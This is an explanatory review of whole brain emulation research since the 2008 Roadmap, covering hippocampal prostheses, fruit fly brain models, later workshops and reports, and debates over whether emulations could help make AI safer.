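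In the test closest to replacing a piece of brain, Berger's group chemically damaged the link between CA3 and CA1 in rats trained to choose, from memory, the option that did not match one shown earlier. The damaged rats succeeded more than 90% of the time with the chip and less than 50% without it. The model also accurately predicted CA1 spikes in eight patients with epilepsy. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, stimulation patterns derived from the model worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency.

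Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried something more ambitious with 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. They wanted to strengthen memories of particular kinds of content:

1. Each patient saw pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles while the team recorded from the hippocampus.
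2. From these recordings, the team worked out a fixed four-second pattern of pulses for each category, different for every patient.
3. In a later session, the patient saw new pictures. On some trials the electrodes delivered the pattern for the picture's own category, on some the pattern for another category, and on some nothing.
4. Between about 15 and 75 minutes later, the patient rated how familiar the pictures looked.

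The team then compared memory with and without stimulation for each combination of patient and category, 67 in all.

| Pattern delivered | Memory significantly better | Significantly worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category as the picture | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Different category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

Matching patterns made a difference in 14 of the 67 combinations, or 20.9%. (The abstract gives 22.4%, which would be 15.) Patterns for the wrong category made a difference in 16. Stimulation evidently affected memory, but Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns were much less specific to their content than the team had hoped.

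The best results came from six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. With matching patterns, their gains outnumbered losses nine to two; otherwise, gains and losses were equal. This is encouraging, but each comparison rested on only six or seven matching trials. Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power at about 10%, so a real effect would usually have gone undetected. Significant results from such small samples also tend to exaggerate effect sizes.

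This trial is the latest human result, but it is not the best test of Koene's idea. Its stimulation patterns were fixed in advance for each category, whereas the earlier device computed CA1's output from CA3's input in real time. In all the human studies, the patient's own hippocampus was still in place. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, the same group writes that a true prosthesis must replace the hippocampus's output.

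In *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* (2026), Dong Song, who helped to develop the model, lists small numbers of electrodes, poorly controlled effects of stimulation and simple tasks among the current limits. The rat experiment supports Koene's claim that a fitted function can stand in for a damaged connection, at least on one task. It can't show that thousands of such functions would work together, since small errors in each could add up. In 2014, Koene suggested testing this as a next project by dividing a piece of tissue into small subsystems, identifying each one, and checking whether the reassembled model behaves like the whole.

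### The fruit fly models

Research on the fruit fly has instead started from structure and added as little else as possible. A whole-brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 has about 125,000 neurons. It combines the connectome with connection strengths set by counting synapses, data on which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. Each neuron is a single point, as in a typical level 4 model, and its running total of inputs leaks away if nothing more arrives. Nobody recorded each neuron's input and output to build the model, yet such models reproduce the known dynamics of some of the fly's circuits.

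In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported "91% behavior accuracy", which he didn't define, and took it as a sign of how much information the wiring alone contains. He noted that the connectome didn't include the body, so the team couldn't trace the motor neurons and had to connect the brain to the simulated body using what was already known about the brain's commands. He also noted that the model has no rules for changing synapses, so the fly can't form long-term memories.

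Koene's Carboncopies Foundation disputed the claim in an unsigned article, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The article points out that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on. It argues that in such a simple environment, even a random signal could produce something that looks like a fly. One could test this by scrambling the connectome and seeing whether the behaviour survives, but neither Andregg nor the foundation reports having done so. A separate critique, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, also rejects the claim.

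Beside the moving fly, the video also showed activity from a second model, which covers the visual system and was developed by Lappalainen and colleagues. Its wiring is a template based on many samples of the same circuit in the connectome, and its developers trained it on a task. Such training is another way to fill in values that a scan leaves out, but values that work may not match those in any actual fly.

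The Carboncopies Foundation objects to treating the brain as a "black box" and wants researchers to check whether the neurons inside a model fire in the same patterns as in a living fly. Researchers can learn very little about what 125,000 neurons are doing from a few commands to a virtual body. The objection is consistent with "It's the signals that matter!" because Koene's plan treats the brain as many small boxes and calls for recording and comparing the signals between them.

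In 2014 Muehlhauser asked Koene when scientists would emulate a fruit fly's brain. Koene preferred the fly to the roundworm *C. elegans* as a test because, he said, the worm's 302 neurons don't spike and each does the work of a whole brain region. He guessed that a first, draft emulation was at least 15 to 17 years away, which means 2029 to 2031 at the earliest. He allowed five to seven years before anyone could propose such a project and eight to ten to carry it out, though that adds up to 13 to 17 years. He also assumed that methods for recording brain activity would advance as fast in the next five years as connectomics had in the previous five.

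Researchers now have the connectome, but recording has lagged behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The first whole-brain fly models came sooner than Koene expected, and without the recordings he thought they would need. Whether they count as draft emulations depends on the standard. The 2026 fly model doesn't learn, so it can't meet success criterion 4, let alone 5. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested testing criterion 5 directly by training an insect, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation still responds as trained, but Andregg reports no such test.

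## How later workshops, reports and AI debates used the Roadmap

In 2014 Koene told Muehlhauser that the Roadmap was not really a roadmap, and in 2019 his Carboncopies Foundation began work on a new version. Its *Oxford Roadmap Review* announced an online workshop to open a "critical review" of the 2008 report. The workshop was meant to bring back some of the 2007 participants alongside newer researchers, and the foundation planned to prepare the update with FHI.

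### The 2019 review

The foundation's pages give different dates for the start of the review. The announcement and the event listing, Carboncopies Foundation's *Review of the Oxford Roadmap on Whole Brain Emulation* (2019), give 1 June 2019. Koene's essay introducing the second event, *Where We Go From Here* (2019), twice gives 16 June. His date is more likely to be right because he wrote after the event, whereas the other texts were written before it. A postponement would explain the difference, but neither page mentions one.

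Few of the 2007 participants seem to have returned. Koene names five speakers at the first event, and only one of them, Hayworth, had taken part in 2007. Hayworth spoke about preserving brains, and Song spoke about the hippocampal prosthesis.

Koene criticizes the Roadmap more gently in his essay than in his 2014 interview. He calls it "necessarily incomplete at the time" and says it concentrated on some of the problems of WBE. The gap he names is electrophysiology, the electrical recordings that researchers would have to make at a very large number of sites in a living brain. He considers preserving brain tissue "scientifically a solved matter" and scanning its wiring mostly an engineering problem, but says the way to large-scale recording is "a little murkier".

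Koene also says he would be extremely surprised if anyone achieved WBE within 20 years, and equally surprised if nobody had within 100, provided that science and the economy carry on as they have. Counting from 2019, that gives a range of 2039 to 2119. Sandberg and Bostrom's "before mid-century" would fall in the first eleven years of this range. Koene doesn't derive his dates from trends in computing or anything else, so they are best read as an experienced researcher's intuition.

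For the second event, on 21 September, Koene asked the speakers to imagine that it was 2030 and a complete map of a fruit fly's brain already existed, and to explain how they would turn it into a working emulation. He also asked what the success criteria should be and whether scale separation worried them. The wiring diagram came out in 2024, but without most of the molecular labels he had in mind. Success criteria and scale separation are both in the Roadmap, but the emphasis on recording and on building models from data is Koene's own.

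### The 2023 workshop

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, held a two-day workshop near Oxford on 22 and 23 May 2023. The institute's president, Allison Duettmann, chaired it with Sandberg. Four of the thirteen people thanked in the Roadmap took part: Hanson, Hayworth, Huffman and Koene. Duettmann writes in the workshop report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), that as far as the organisers knew, nobody had evaluated WBE comprehensively since 2008, so they evidently didn't count the Carboncopies review.

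The organisers had a new reason to return to the subject because many people had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, much sooner than before. The workshop covered how far the technology for WBE had come, what steps remained, whether a concerted effort could speed them up, and whether there were ethical or strategic reasons not to try.

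Sandberg reviewed progress since the Roadmap and called it gradual but significant. He still considered interpreting brain scans a challenge, and he wanted researchers to think about ethics and security early. Koene spoke about how to shorten the path to WBE. He again put system identification ahead of collecting more data, and recommended starting with simulated tissue, where researchers can check their results, before moving to real brains. He also warned that small errors accumulate and that the number of possible parameter combinations grows very rapidly as models get larger.

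Two other speakers raised problems for any model made only of neurons and synapses. Renaud Jolivet argued that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, contribute to its computations. Barry Bentley reported that in the roundworm *C. elegans*, only about 1% of the pairs of neurons with correlated activity have a synapse between them. Two neurons can fire together because they respond to the same third neuron, so this figure is weaker evidence against such models than it may seem. But Bentley also cited molecular evidence that many of the worm's chemical signals reach cells without passing through a synapse, and a scan of the wiring alone would miss those signals.

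The participants then formed groups and voted on project proposals, and the top three received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. First place went to a survey of methods for imaging brain tissue. Second place went to a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons, check that the copy had kept a memory, and work up to more complex systems. This plan closely resembles Koene's recommendation, but the workshop report doesn't list the group's members. Third place went to a project on brain–computer interfaces for AI safety.

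The workshop's participants didn't settle whether WBE could arrive in time to make AI safer, but they broadly agreed that the Roadmap needed an update. They outlined the chapters of a "roadmap 2.0" for publication at the following year's workshop. Foresight later helped fund the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Zanichelli and colleagues began in November 2024.

### The Carboncopies update

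Carboncopies is still working on its own update. It plans to post draft sections for public comment and publish some of them in journals, with input from a series of workshops. So far, one section has appeared in a journal, Linssen and Koene's paper on fidelity. A second, on the philosophy of mind, is available as a draft.

Linssen and Koene mention the Roadmap's eleven levels in one sentence of their fidelity section, and describe them slightly wrongly. They say the finest level tracks individual molecules and the coarsest treats a whole population of neurons as one equation, but those are levels 10 and 3 on a scale that runs from 1 (coarsest) to 11 (finest).

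Linssen and Koene then replace the single scale with many separate choices for an emulation's builders, including how many compartments to give each neuron, how long to spend correcting errors in the wiring, how many bits to use for each number and how short to make each time step. Halving the time step typically doubles the computing, but steps that are too long can make neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't. Nobody knows in advance whether extra computing power would be better used for shorter steps or more compartments.

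They use their battery of tests to decide, and they call the match between an emulation's scores and the original person's its "fidelity". One of the tests is the N-back task, in which a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one N places earlier. If the original person manages N = 3 and the emulation manages N = 5, the emulation has a better memory, but its fidelity is lower than if it had also managed N = 3.

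This is more practical than choosing a level and hoping it is detailed enough. It also offers a way to measure success criterion 5, resemblance to a particular individual. But there is no agreed set of tests or passing score, and Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient. Waking up as software might also change someone's personality, so they suggest testing the emulation immediately. They expect companies to sell cheaper and more expensive grades of emulation, which could leave poorer people with worse minds.

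Koene's draft section *From Structure to Self* (2025) takes up questions that the 2007 organisers kept off the programme. He argues that the purpose of an emulation determines what data it needs, and that the tests for a medical emulation depend on assumptions about consciousness and personal identity. He also asks whether it is ethical to discard imperfect emulations while searching for a good one.

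### The Brain Emulation Challenge

Koene and six colleagues presented the foundation's largest project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, as a poster at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in San Diego in November 2025. It addresses what they call the translation problem, which is how to turn brain data into a working model. As described in Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), it works like this:

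1. An extended version of NETMORPH grows a population of artificial neurons and marks the places where synapses could form.
2. A second program chooses some of those places, sets the strength of each synapse, and trains the network to perform a function that only the organisers know.
3. The software takes virtual measurements of the network. These include electron-microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow. The organisers can add realistic noise and artefacts.
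4. Competitors receive only the measurements and try to build a working emulation from them.
5. The organisers score each emulation mainly on whether it performs the hidden function, and secondarily on how closely its activity and structure match the original's.

The 2008 proposal for artificial test data was much narrower:

| | Roadmap's proposal (2008) | Brain Emulation Challenge (2025) |
|---|---|---|
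| Ground truth | Wiring | Wiring, activity and function |
| Data for researchers | Virtual slices | Virtual slices and recordings |
| Task | Trace the wiring | Build a working emulation |
| Scoring | Not specified | Function first, then activity and structure |

Unlike the earlier idea, the Challenge turns only some of the near-contacts between branches into synapses, so software can't score well by guessing a connection at every one.

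Koene and NETMORPH are part of both the Roadmap's proposal and the Challenge, and the Challenge's software clearly descends from NETMORPH. It is unknown whether the idea for the Challenge also came from the Roadmap. The foundation doesn't make that connection. It names other inspirations, ImageNet (a set of labelled pictures that sped up research on computer vision) and the machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Research* likewise mentions ImageNet but not the 2008 test data.

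A good score would show that a method can recover the mechanisms the organisers put into their artificial brains, but not which mechanisms matter in real brains. For example, if an artificial brain has no hormones, a method that ignores hormones loses no points. The foundation accepts that success on synthetic data doesn't guarantee success on biological data. The hidden function is also an imperfect test, because a network could perform it in a different way from the original. Such a network would be a simulation in the Roadmap's sense. The secondary scores should detect some of these cases.

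No results are available yet. In 2026 the Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* still listed the launch as a goal for the coming year.

### The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025

The most thorough reassessment of the field since 2008 came from a different group, Zanichelli and colleagues, who released a preprint in October 2025 and the final version in January 2026. They adopt Sandberg and Bostrom's formal distinction between simulation and emulation, and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make something up, while an emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

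They also set a minimum standard, which the Roadmap lacked. According to the summary of the final version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a "minimal brain emulation" must:

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome;
- distinguish between types of cell;
- use at least point neurons;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

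This is close to the Roadmap's level 4, except that the list doesn't require synapses to change with use. A model could therefore qualify without being able to form new memories.

In the report, "whole brain" means at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume; the preprint had required 90% of the neurons. The fly model by Shiu, who co-wrote the report, has about 125,000 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or 89%, which is below both the 95% and 90% thresholds.

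In the preprint, Zanichelli and colleagues make little use of the Roadmap's levels and rate models on several separate scales, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types and the ability to learn. Separate scales are useful because a model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another, which a single level number would not show. They cite the Roadmap's computing estimates for a human brain as a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS, which covers levels 3 to 9 but leaves out the estimate of 10⁴³ for level 10.

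The report is organised around three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and modelling it on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues find large advances in all three since 2008. Researchers can now record about a hundred times as much data from neurons at one time. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first *C. elegans* connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even so, the best recordings cover only about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, and most are too slow to show single spikes.

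MxSchons GmbH, the company that coordinated the report, writes in *Press & Media* that the main bottleneck is data, "not hardware or algorithms". Carboncopies concluded nearly the opposite in December 2025, writing that the bottleneck was no longer data collection alone but building and validating models. Still, both groups think that maps of the wiring have advanced much faster than recordings of activity, and both want better ways to infer a neuron's function from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording wiring and activity in the same small animals, while Carboncopies wants to practise on artificial brains first.

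For testing, Zanichelli and colleagues return to the Roadmap's standard that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. They say this approach underlies ZAPBench, a test in which a model is given 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and must predict the next 30 seconds. ZAPBench measures the accuracy of the predictions regardless of how the model produces them, so it can't by itself distinguish an emulation from a simulation. They therefore recommend adding tests of behaviour and of how a model responds when researchers switch neurons on or off.

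Koene had argued since at least 2012 that recordings matter as much as scans, and the report gives the two equal importance. That doesn't show that he influenced the report, since many neuroscientists hold the same view. The report thanks about forty experts, including Sandberg and Hayworth but not Koene. Sandberg and Bostrom's influence is explicit in the report's definitions and in its use of 2008 as the starting point for measuring progress.

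In May 2026 the Allen Institute, where one of the authors works, reported an estimate that emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish were three to eight years away. It put human emulation "a few decades away", which is compatible with Koene's range.

### Emulation and the risks of AI

The case for WBE as a safety measure starts from the idea that an emulated person would have human values from the outset, because the software copies a human brain. The organisers of the 2023 workshop hoped that such minds might arrive early enough to reduce the danger from AI whose goals conflict with ours. Emulations of trusted people might supervise AI systems, give them feedback during training, or work on aligning them. The organisers acknowledged that this could work only if AGI was not too close, a concerted effort could speed up WBE significantly, and that effort didn't create other dangers.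 This case uses the Roadmap as its technical starting point, and Sandberg has been involved in both.

A 2026 essay, *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, concludes that emulations would probably come too late to matter. Its author, who used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations, expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. WBE would then take about another year, even with help from superhuman AI, because there is a limit to how fast the laboratory work can go. Researchers would have to work out how neurons change over time and test the whole method on mice before scanning a human brain.

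The first emulations would also be expensive. The author estimates that each would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $40,000 an hour. An emulation running at five times human speed would cost $8,000 per hour of human-equivalent work, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The author also doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system, because small errors in the model could affect the emulation like a drug.

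The essay also estimates what an early investment would achieve. The author thinks emulations could help only if governments paused AI development worldwide and the pause lasted long enough. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulations take T months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed during those months. The probability of that is about

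hΔe^(−hT)

which is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With T = 12 months and Δ = 0.3 months, the gain from spending $100 million now, this comes to 0.9%. The author lowers it to 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, and multiplies by two more guesses. One is a 1% chance that such a pause happens and emulations are useful. The other is that they would then cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. The result is a reduction in risk of three in a million.

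That number is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. If the chance of a useful pause were 10%, the result would be ten times larger. The conclusion that emulations would arrive late is more reliable because it doesn't depend on those guesses. The essay relies mainly on the 2025 report for its facts about brains, so the Roadmap's influence on it is largely indirect.

A more serious objection is that WBE research could make things worse. Participants at the 2023 workshop discussed whether a better understanding of human cognition would speed up AI. The argument is that some parts of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will understand some of the brain's methods of learning and reasoning long before they can emulate a person. AI developers could use those partial results immediately, while the safety benefit would come only once emulation of a person works. Filling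 the remaining gaps with machine learning would add to the problem, because it would make the model more capable without making it more human.

Much here depends on the Roadmap's assumption of non-organicism, that people can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. If that is right, a project could produce an emulation by scanning and copying a brain while learning little that is useful for AI. Mapping the wiring would then be fairly safe. System identification, Koene's priority, looks riskier because its purpose is to find out what the components compute. The 2026 essay, however, estimates that investing $100 million in WBE would bring AGI forward by only about a day. That estimate assumes that neuroscience will contribute little to AI, which the objection disputes.

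Koene's 2023 talk puts him among those who want WBE sooner, but the published summary gives only his technical advice, not his view of the AI argument. The stated vision of his foundation, Carboncopies, is "an expedited future where whole brain emulation benefits humanity and individuals". Carboncopies says it began its ethics framework for WBE partly because people often considered the ethics of AI only after deploying it. The framework covers researchers' responsibilities, patients' consent, fair access and the wider effects on society.
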